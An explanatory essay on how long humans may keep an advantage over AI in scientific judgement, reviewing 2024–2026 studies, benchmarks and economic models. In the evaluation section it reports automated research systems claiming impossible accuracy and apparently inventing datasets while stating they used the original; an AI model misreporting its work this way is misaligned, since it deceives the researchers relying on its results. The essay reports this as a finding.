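# How long humans may keep an advantage over AI in scientific judgement

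## What scientific judgement is and why its future is in question

Scientific judgement means deciding which questions to pursue, what will probably work, what to try next and which results to believe. The rest of research is execution: writing code, running experiments, computing and drafting. The same person has usually done both, and there was little reason to separate them until AI systems began to take over execution. When people say what science will still need humans for, they now most often name judgement, which AI researchers call research taste. The question of how long humans will stay better at it only arises if AI capabilities keep growing.

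By late 2026 AI does a large and rising share of the execution, at least in AI research itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimated in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* that in October its agents (AI models that use tools over many steps, for instance to run code) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warned that some of that rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October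 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and credited AI with most of the acceleration, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### One project, from question to publication

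FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin and used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that causes vision loss. The work led to a paper in *Nature*. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη χωρίς τους επιστήμονες*, a Greek article of May 2026, describes the work in enough detail to show who did what.

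People chose the disease, a judgement they did not delegate. Robin then went through the scientific literature, which is execution. It also proposed treatment strategies and picked candidate molecules, which is judgement, because choosing one molecule over another means predicting which will work better. Robin designed the experiments but could not carry them out, so researchers did the laboratory work and gave it the measurements, which it analysed to plan the next round. Throughout the process, people weighed the hypotheses and checked the results for misreadings. By the team's own estimate, the process was about 200 times faster than a conventional one.

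In this project, humans did the manual labour, while the software made some of the decisions that a senior scientist would once have made, such as choosing molecules and the next experiment. This fits badly with the common picture in which machines execute and humans judge. Execution and judgement are kinds of work, and who does each varies from project to project and year to year.

### Four kinds of decision

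Judgement in a project like Robin's comes down to four activities: choosing questions, predicting outcomes, deciding the next step, and evaluating proposals and results.

Choosing a question includes stating it so that an answer would be useful, and an episode from July 2026 shows how much can go wrong at this step. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, reports that Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's hypothesis-generating system Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Co-Scientist mistook the protein clusters under study for the drug when they were the target, and Pertl and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting the mistake. Overnight it then read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107.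 The remaining strategy was to glue the clusters together instead of dissolving them, which the two biologists had never considered. When Pertl repeated the request some weeks later with the budget and deadlines of a real doctorate, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

Predicting outcomes means estimating whether an idea will work before anyone spends money testing it. Co-Scientist did this when it threw out 107 of its own proposals, though nobody knows how many were good. A cleaner way to measure this skill is to show a judge two ideas whose results are known and ask which did better. The score, called pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better idea, and guessing gives 50%. A model's score means little without a human baseline, the score of human experts on the same test.

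During an investigation, a researcher has to decide after each result whether to continue, change course or give up. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolated this skill by fixing the research problem in advance and having each model design experiments that a separate coding agent carried out, so that programming skill would not be mistaken for judgement. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the better attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date), exceeded this baseline in October 2026.

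The last activity is evaluation, which means judging which proposals deserve funding, which papers deserve publication, and which findings are real. AI systems have failed at this in ways that a careful student would not. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two automated research systems from early 2025 on data to which they had added noise. One system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible. Both seem at times to have invented a dataset, analysed it, and written in the final report that they had used the original, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. More recent output is far stronger, but somebody still has to check it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems so that researchers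 could verify and interpret them, as Ziare.com reported in *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* (2026).

"Research taste" can refer to any mixture of these four, and much confusion comes from that. Sherburn defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret what comes back, but measures only the experimental part. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, define it as judgement about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. They had models write research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction and fell far behind in concrete approaches. So within about a month one test put a model ahead of human experts in research taste and another put models well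 behind, and the two do not contradict each other. (A proposal can also miss what a community went on to publish because it was the better idea.)

### "For now"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, most clearly states the claim that humans still hold the advantage but may not hold it long. They write, "An area of human comparative advantage, for now, is research taste and judgment". They include in this choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. In economics, having a comparative advantage in a task means giving up less other work to do it, which does not require being better at it. Favaro and Clark appear to mean simply that people are better, since they also report large gaps in Claude's performance at choosing goals.

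In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. By the division above, the agents had already taken over prediction and the choice of next steps in this project, and humans kept the question and the standard of success. The problem was a favourable one because the agents had a single number to improve, and the method they found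 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

It is uncertain how long "for now" will last, and Favaro and Clark describe two possibilities. In one, more computing power and data cannot give AI the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. AI would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the neural-network design that all current frontier models use. Humans would continue to set directions, each steering far more work than before, and research would still speed up a great deal.

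The other reading is that taste is one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Favaro and Clark lean this way. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability Anthropic can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. Their evidence on judgement is thin, and they call it narrow themselves. It comes mainly from a test in which Claude's proposed next step beat the researcher's more often in April 2026 than five months earlier, and the moments tested were chosen because the researcher had gone wrong. The comparison with jokes is also weaker than it looks. People can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke works, so a model in training can get feedback on thousands of attempts, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good.

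The essay considers the objection that if choosing the problem matters most, automating the rest changes little. Favaro and Clark answer that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for AI research, but it applies less clearly to sciences where an experiment takes a season.

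### The case that judgement stays human, and the case that it does not

People expect scientific judgement to remain human for different reasons, and not all of these are predictions about what AI can do. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at The Alan Turing Institute in London, told Undark that science is a shared practice of interpretation and negotiation among people with values of their own, and that a predictive model gets only a small part of this. Benchmark scores could not refute his claim, but the claim does not imply that a model will choose worse experiments. Mohseni (2026) gives a reason humans could keep the role even after losing their advantage. He argues in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that science exists to give people a lasting collective understanding of the world, so accountable humans should decide which questions matter and what findings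 mean, even if AI would do it better.

Only the argument from training bears on how long the human advantage may last. Luke Drago argued in *The Future of Taste* in early 2025 that there is less data on good direction-setting than on good code, that the output has no correct answer to check against, and that feedback on a long bet arrives only after someone has made the bet and waited. He was unsure of this even then, and ended by allowing that the next model might have better taste than anyone. A newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, gives a commercial reason instead, that taste requires rejecting most things while AI products have to please everybody. That argument is about novels and films, and it applies poorly to a company that wants an automated researcher for its own use, since the company gains nothing from one that agrees with every hypothesis.

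The largest body of evidence on this side comes from *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect is absent) unprompted, which humans do more freely, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the experts. Yet the study also contains the best reply to Drago, because the feedback it used for training did not take years to arrive. After further training on the scientists' ratings, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, beat the leading models at predicting those ratings by up to 27% and closed the gap to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the model learned what scientists like, and Evans also found that scientists favour ideas resembling their own. The two camps' most important disagreement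 is probably over whether scientists' approval of an idea can stand in for its eventual success.

Others expect automation soon, and several of them are working on it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), it set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but added that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings as a sign that AI able to build its own successors could be less than a year away, though he calls this extrapolation naive. It also leaves out METR's other finding. According to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, reprinted in ETV Bharat's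 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. One OpenAI researcher quoted by iXBT believes that he is a better judge than AI of which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all sure that this will last.

Human scientific judgement may weaken, although nearly everyone in this dispute treats it as fixed. Infobae notes that judging whether an AI-generated idea is sound can take more knowledge than ever, while students get fewer chances to acquire that knowledge by doing the work. Scientists learn to recognise a bad result through years of dealing with failed experiments and mislabelled data, and AI is taking over that work. If fewer people do it, human judgement could get worse, and models would surpass it sooner without having improved.

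## What would count as the end of the human advantage

People could go on judging science for years after AI becomes better at it, or they could lose the work while they are still better. Comparative advantage helps to explain why. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it, even if another party has an absolute advantage, meaning it can do the task better or with fewer resources. So even if AI had an absolute advantage in every part of research, it might still make sense for people to do some of it.

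### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a scientist can judge two research proposals or run one experiment, while an AI can judge three proposals or run 30 experiments. The AI is faster at both, but the scientist has the comparative advantage in judging, because judging a proposal takes the scientist as long as half an experiment and takes the AI as long as ten.

A laboratory might have 16 proposals to judge in an eight-hour day. If the scientist judges them all, the AI can spend the day on experiments and run 240. If the AI judges them, it needs five hours and 20 minutes, which leaves it time for 80 experiments, and the scientist runs another eight, for a total of 88. The laboratory therefore runs more experiments when the scientist does the judging, even though the AI judges faster.

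This result depends on the AI's time being scarce. The scientist's day of judging was valuable because it freed five hours and 20 minutes of AI time. If the laboratory can rent another AI for $3 an hour, that time is worth $16. An hour of the scientist's judging cannot be worth more than 40 minutes of AI time, because the laboratory could buy the 40 minutes instead. If AIs are idle, the judging is worth nothing. Even a fixed stock of computing power can become cheap in this way. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), it keeps its price only while its throughput limits production.

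The example also assumes that the AI can run experiments while the scientist judges. In much research the next experiment depends on the last verdict, so the AI has to wait. The scientist needs 30 minutes to reach a verdict and the AI needs 20, so even if the scientist starts at once, the laboratory runs five fewer experiments than it would if the AI judged. If the verdict waits 16 hours, until the next morning, the laboratory loses enough time to run 480 experiments, while the AI could have judged the proposal in the time it takes to run ten. Programmers already face a version of this problem. According to MIT Sloan, reviewing AI-written code line by line is becoming less workable as systems produce more than anyone can audit, and the code often ships anyway.

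The comparison so far assumes that both verdicts are equally good. Now suppose that a verdict decides which of two lines of work to pursue, and that experiments on the wrong line are wasted. The scientist picks the right line 70% of the time and the AI 75%. Using the scientist saves nine and a half experiments (the AI's ten minus the scientist's half), but wastes, on average, an extra 5% of the experiments that the verdict directs. The saving equals the waste when the verdict directs 190 experiments, which the AI runs in a little over six hours. If the verdict directs more than that, the AI should judge. If the scientist had the five-point lead instead, the scientist should judge even when the AI's time is free, as long as the wait is short.

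Comparative advantage protects human judges mainly in small decisions. Decisions about what to work on for months should go to whichever judge makes them better, human or AI, so tests comparing the quality of their judgements matter a great deal for how long the human role lasts.

### Why a comparative advantage may pay badly

Economists disagree more about how much comparative advantage would be worth than about comparative advantage itself. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes the hopeful case that people might always have plenty of well-paid work however good AI gets. Many readers took an earlier version as a promise, and the author now stresses that this outcome is only a possibility.

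In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who has advised Anthropic since May 2025, argues that the logic of specialisation stops holding as computing power grows. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as advancing science and making decisions, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. If AI did some kinds of bottleneck work and people did the rest, AI's part would keep expanding while the human part stayed fixed, and growth would stall. He concludes that AI must end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

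If the laboratory needs one verdict for every 15 experiments, the scientist can supply them all when there is one AI. But with a thousand AIs, the scientist's 16 verdicts a day are less than 0.2% of what the laboratory needs, and the AIs have to supply the rest. The scientist still has a comparative advantage in judging and still spends the day doing it, but without the scientist the laboratory would lose less than 0.1% of its output.

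In Restrepo's model, people doing bottleneck work earn the value of the computing power they save, like the 40 minutes of AI time above. The wage for a skill s is W(s) = A × CEU(s), where A is the output of one unit of computing power and CEU(s) is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work that people with the skill can do. In his basic model, A and CEU(s) settle at fixed values while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. When he adds scientific work and treats all of it as a bottleneck, the pace of discovery comes to depend on the growth of computing power instead of the number of scientists.

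But Restrepo also finds that total wages end up no lower than before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do all economically valuable work. He argues that a group of workers could always cut themselves off and produce as they did before. He accepts that this argument fails if they need land, energy or other scarce resources that the automated economy also uses. Some workers can also lose a great deal even if total wages rise.

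Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation reaches steadily harder ones. If there is no hardest task, and enough hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task, wages collapse when automation reaches it, and they may fall earlier if machines make labour too plentiful. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, wages collapsed. This conflicts with Restrepo's result less than it seems to, because he starts from an economy with no computing power, and they start from one in which machines already raise people's productivity and wages. By their equations, full automation leaves workers earning what they would produce without machines, which is consistent with his minimum.

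*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives a model closer to scientific judgement. "Geniuses" in this model create new knowledge to answer a question, and the value of their answer falls with the square of the distance d between the question and what people already know. A human answer is worth 1 − ηd² and an AI answer 1 − η_AI d², where η and η_AI measure how hard it is for each to create new knowledge. The human lead is therefore (η_AI − η)d², which grows with distance, so human geniuses end up on the questions furthest from existing knowledge. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that η_AI is at least as large as η, meaning that AI is never the better genius. They also assume an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. If AI became even slightly better, humans would lose their place, because comparative advantage protects the weaker worker only when the stronger one's time is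 scarce.

One simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that AI's competence triples while its ability to coordinate stays low. Human coordinators keep their jobs because the AI never learns to coordinate, even though it is far more competent than they are. People who are more competent than the coordinators but coordinate no better than the AI lose their jobs. In principle, coordinators can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain, but in the simulation wages fall for both groups of people.

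Garicano (2025) argues in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that pay depends on what is scarce and on whether AI can work without a person. When computing power is scarce, people are paid to save it. When it is plentiful and AI can work alone, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and income goes to whoever owns the problems worth solving. When it is plentiful but every piece of work needs a person, all the income goes to people, though expertise pays less because everyone has the same free AI. A rule that a person must approve each result could then do more for scientists' pay than an advantage in judgement would.

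Garicano also describes how the collapse might not happen. If turning a messy need into a clear, checkable task costs less than the AI's solution is worth, firms keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again. In science, much of choosing a question is creating such tasks. If AI can do that as well, people no longer earn anything extra for it.

A role can therefore survive after the reason it paid well has gone. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that, across knowledge work, AI removes the extra pay people earn for having scarce skills but may leave their jobs in place. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, Andrews (2026) uses the same reasoning to advise economics doctoral students. He expects high returns to taste and problem selection if models stay bad at them, but thinks investing in any skill will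 probably be pointless if models do all intellectual work better.

High pay for scientific judgement is not evidence that the human advantage will last. In Restrepo's model, if the need for better algorithms is what holds automation back, a skill earns a premium until AI can do the last task that requires it, and then the wage drops at once. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* gives a precedent from the textile industry. After machines took over spinning in the 1760s, hand-loom weavers had cheap yarn and high demand for their work, and more people took up the trade. Power looms ended the boom in the early 1800s.

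### Four end points

Expert parity is the point at which AI judges as well as human experts on a stated test. Matching the typical expert is different from matching the best one. Sherburn's *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two expert attempts as its baseline. That is a harder standard than the typical expert, but a field's best scientist may never have taken part. The difference between the typical and the best expert matters most where a few people's decisions direct everyone else's work. A funder that relies on hundreds of reviewers could change its practice once AI matches the typical reviewer, while an institute choosing a director would want to know whether AI matches the best expert.

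Human judgement may still add value after AI has overtaken the best expert, in the sense that people and AI together may do better than AI alone. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 proposals correctly and a scientist would judge 70 correctly. If the scientist overrules the AI in the ten cases they feel surest about and is right in seven of them, the pair gets 84 right. If the scientist is right in only three of the ten, the pair gets 76, which is worse than the AI alone. A weaker judge helps as long as they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI.

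So the end points need not come in a fixed order. If typical reviewers are bad at judging when to overrule the AI, they stop adding value while the best expert is still ahead of it. If even the best experts have fallen behind but know things the AI does not, they may keep helping for years, and the histories of chess and weather forecasting give some idea of how long. The transitional period starts when AI matches people at execution and lasts until human judgement stops adding value, even if AI reaches parity with typical experts or the best ones before then.

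People can keep a paid role for many years after AI matches them on a test. Garicano gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Garicano's explanation is that real cases vary more than the benchmarks do, and that legal liability keeps a person in the process. Because of that variation, radiologists probably still add value, so their pay does not show that a role can outlast its usefulness.

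People can also keep a role because readers trust them. An article in The Transmitter predicts that people will go on validating results until readers trust AI more than they trust other people to separate truth from hype. That could happen years after AI becomes better at the task, if readers are slow to notice, or before, if they trust a system that does not deserve it. Paid jobs may also disappear while scientists still add value, if the AI time they save becomes so cheap that the work no longer pays enough to live on. The article estimates that scientists have "30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks".

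### Roles that do not depend on judging better

Some reasons for keeping people in science would remain even if AI judged better than people on every test. People can set the aims of research because they will live with the results. They can answer for research in a way that current AI systems cannot, since nobody can sanction a model as a member of the profession. And if the aim is for people to understand the world, an AI cannot do that for them.

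Mohseni and his co-author Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, turned these reasons into a test in October 2026. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science, and ask which tasks people should hand over anyway. Their test has two parts:

- **Human understanding:** scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
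- **Human direction:** decisions about which questions matter, and what findings mean for people, should stay with people who are accountable for them.

The test permits much automation. AI can check whether results reproduce, and it can propose thousands of hypotheses, as long as a named researcher is responsible for the one they pursue and has real authority to reject the AI's choice. Researchers make the final decision about what a result means. If a computer has verified a proof that nobody can explain, Heidari and Mohseni would label it verified but not yet understood. People could use such a result in the meantime, as doctors use lithium without fully understanding how it works. In an emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the requirement for understanding but not for human direction.

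One objection is that an AI might know what people value better than scientists and funders do. Heidari and Mohseni reply with an analogy to elections. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result has authority only if citizens choose it. The analogy is convincing for the broad aims of research but weaker for the thousands of smaller choices below them, many of which people would delegate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a possible system in which people set social objectives and "virtual research councils" allocate resources. People could then keep formal control of the aims while AI made most of the decisions about which questions to pursue.

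Direction is also hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or simply accepted the one that an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask that the researcher be able to defend it. Their own paper shows the difficulty, since a reader could not have told from the text which parts were Heidari's. She wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI, but she discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Their standard allows this because she endorses the test and answers for it.

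The more serious objection is that people would hold these roles because society chose to reserve them, not because humans had any advantage over AI. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for people even when machines could do it, and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising after full automation becomes possible, but society could stop reserving them.

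Heidari and Mohseni largely accept the premise, since their argument doesn't require people to be better at science than AI. Only one of their reasons concerns something like an advantage, which is that people can check AI independently while nobody has confirmed that it is reliable and pursues human aims. They concede that this reason would weaken if someone could prove both. Their other reasons, that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society should decide its own course, hold however capable AI becomes, so they don't help estimate when AI will judge better than people.

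How long such roles last depends on whether institutions will pay for them. A laboratory that stops waiting for human approval avoids the delays in the worked example, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that AI companies are not bound by scientific norms in the way researchers are. Liability, however, gives institutions a reason to keep people involved. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people keep a role as verifiers of last resort because someone may have to pay for the damage when unchecked AI output is wrong. But the paper attributes their ability to verify to accumulated experience and calls the human advantage in steering AI "strictly provisional".

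That experience may become scarcer as AI takes over the work that builds it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a future scientist who underwrites the work of AI delegates. A scientist who can no longer follow the work could still be paid to sign for it without exercising any scientific judgement.

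## Choosing research questions and proposing ideas

People may keep formal control of research aims, but somebody still has to turn an aim into a proposal with a specific problem and a plan for solving it. AI systems have been writing such proposals since at least 2024. A typical system searches the literature, generates many ideas, ranks them and refines the best.

### How an AI system writes a proposal

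For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a simple system at Stanford for generating research ideas and measured the problems that arose. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, and worked on one topic at a time, such as making language models more factual.

The system first searched an academic database, collected up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance and interest. If the search misses the closest earlier paper, the system will present a known idea as new. People make this mistake too. In 80 of the 298 reviews the team later collected, which covered both human and AI ideas, the reviewer linked to existing work to show that an idea was not novel.

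The model then wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Its prompt included the titles of all its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas kept falling as it wrote more, so a longer run would have added little.

The model was better at predicting conference decisions than at matching experts' judgements of new ideas. The team gave it pairs of submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The decisions were already public, so it may have been helped by having seen them in training. On new ideas, its rankings agreed with expert reviewers' scores only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the experts agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. One of the researchers also picked the best ideas from the pool by hand,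 and only 17 of those 49 were among the model's choices. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, against 4.85 for the model's picks, which suggests that human selection still improved the choice of ideas in 2024.

Newer systems put more effort into refining their proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, the November 2026 comparison of AI proposals with later human research, each agent had up to 20 steps to state a hypothesis, search for papers that might undermine it and redraft. An agent that only reads can learn that somebody has already tried an idea, but not that the idea fails. This refinement can make a proposal clearer and better referenced without making it more likely to work.

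### The same ideas before and after anyone tried them

To compare the system with people, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one idea each on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel (5.64 against 4.84), a difference that held up in every statistical test, but overall scores were about equal. The human ideas were not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

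The reviewers were judging proposals that nobody had tested. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by randomly assigning one idea to each of 43 researchers. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the result. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

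| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended lower, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Some of the fall could also be chance, because scores that are high by luck tend to come down. The AI ideas in the follow-up started with an excitement score of 5.7, while the average in the first study was 5.2 for ideas picked by the model and 5.5 for ideas picked by hand. Even from 5.2, the drop to 3.9 is large.

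Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the untested proposals had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results noticed that many methods barely improved on simpler ones, that comparisons were missing, and how much computing the methods needed. Six AI proposals had included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

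An idea's score before execution was mostly a weak guide to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to do worse. So if people had an advantage in these studies, it was in thinking of ideas that held up when tested, not in recognising them beforehand. Being poor at judging untested ideas matters less as testing gets easier, because a laboratory whose agents can test 20 ideas in a week has less need to guess which one is best. In 2025, however, Si and colleagues still considered coding agents too unreliable to test ideas this way.

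Both studies used a 2024 model, so they are out of date as evidence of AI capability. They also covered only new ways of prompting language models.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to do, instead of relying on reviewers' guesses. A team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University took the literature of four fields as it stood at the end of 2025: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals from this literature, usually 300 for each combination of model, field and set-up. Some agents were given only the field, while others received a topic, a map of popular directions, or access to other agents' proposals. The team compared these proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

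Citation matching measures whether agents build on the same work as researchers. The overlap between two documents is the number of papers that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 20 papers and they share five, the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. The team found the closest 2026 paper for each proposal and averaged the overlaps (a), then found the closest proposal for each 2026 paper and averaged those (b). The score is 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if the proposals both resemble real papers and cover the range of those papers. Researchers in the same field also cite different papers, so the team scored the 2026 papers against one another for comparison. They scored between 16% and 21%, and the agents' score was about 26% of that.

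Idea matching compares summaries that have five parts, namely type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each part of each 2026 paper, a language model checked whether any of the five nearest proposals agreed with the paper. Rarer agreements count for more, because each part is weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree on that part with another human paper. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6. The human level on this measure is only 11% to 14%, and the agents reached 18% of that level, so they matched about 2% of the weighted content of the human papers.

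The agents had the most trouble with approaches and plans. One 2026 paper dealt with models that must repeatedly load components, called experts, from slow storage. It retrained the part of the model that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B worked on the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting from the prompt which experts it would need. Another agent running Qwen3.8-27B did propose the retraining, but such matches were rare. In one analysis of automated research, the agents that could see one another's proposals covered more than 90% of the community's tasks and methods, weighted by how often researchers used them, but only half of the combinations of task and method.

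The comparison was not quite fair to the agents. Someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, while the agents' library ended the previous December. The agents' few hundred proposals also had to match a literature of thousands of papers, though the number of proposals had only a limited effect. When the team made some groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, the groups' scores rose slowly and then levelled off.

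The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The team tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. These were not the strongest models available, and several are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. The team did not test Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the human baseline for experimental judgement in *TasteVal*. The 26% and 18% are therefore weak evidence of how far the best AI of late 2026 is from human researchers.

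### Whether resembling human work is good taste

A proposal that matches no later paper might be a bad idea or one that the community overlooked. *IdeaTaste* asked 11 reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers from 0 to 100, without knowing which were which. The proposals scored close to the papers on presentation (58 against 63) but well below them on expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that matched no later paper had the lowest expected success, at 47, and *IdeaTaste* concluded that they were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

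That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The reviewers correctly labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. They also read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which makes its success much easier to judge than that of an untested proposal. Most failed human projects never become papers, so the comparison leaves them out. Proposals without a counterpart received almost the same overall rating as the others (38 against 39), so the case against them rests on forecasts of success, which were unreliable in the studies by Si and his co-authors.

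A reasonable argument for using later papers as the standard is that researchers spend months on the projects they choose, which is better evidence of what they believe than a score on a form. But they also follow fashion and work on what their laboratory is equipped to do. *IdeaTaste* describes matching later papers as agreement with a community's choices, not as a measure of scientific merit.

Its own results support that caution. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest by a wide margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet reviewers scored its proposals above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Leakage does not explain Llama 4 Scout's higher match rate, since its training data ended before any of the 2026 papers existed, while the newer models may have seen some of them.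 Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match.

Measuring how closely a model's choices match people's is also unsuitable for determining when the human advantage ends, because a model that chose better questions than people do could score lower as a result.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a simpler test in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, published in November. They used 19 recent machine-learning papers to make 80 pairs of possible next steps, each matching a paper's own suggestion for future work with an alternative from a similar paper. Models were given the project's goal and results and chose between the two steps, seeing each pair in both orders. Random guessing would pick the paper's own suggestion both times in 25% of pairs. The eight models, all from 2025, did so in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and picked the alternative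 both times in another 15.0% to 36.2%.

Claude Opus 4.5's disagreements with the authors were not obviously mistakes. In one case, a system of agents sent tasks to the right place 90% of the time, and its authors wanted to connect it more closely to scientific computing tools. Claude preferred to make it reliable over long tasks first, because ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only about 35% of the time. When Trehan and Chopra asked Claude to predict what the system's authors would choose, it switched to the authors' answer.

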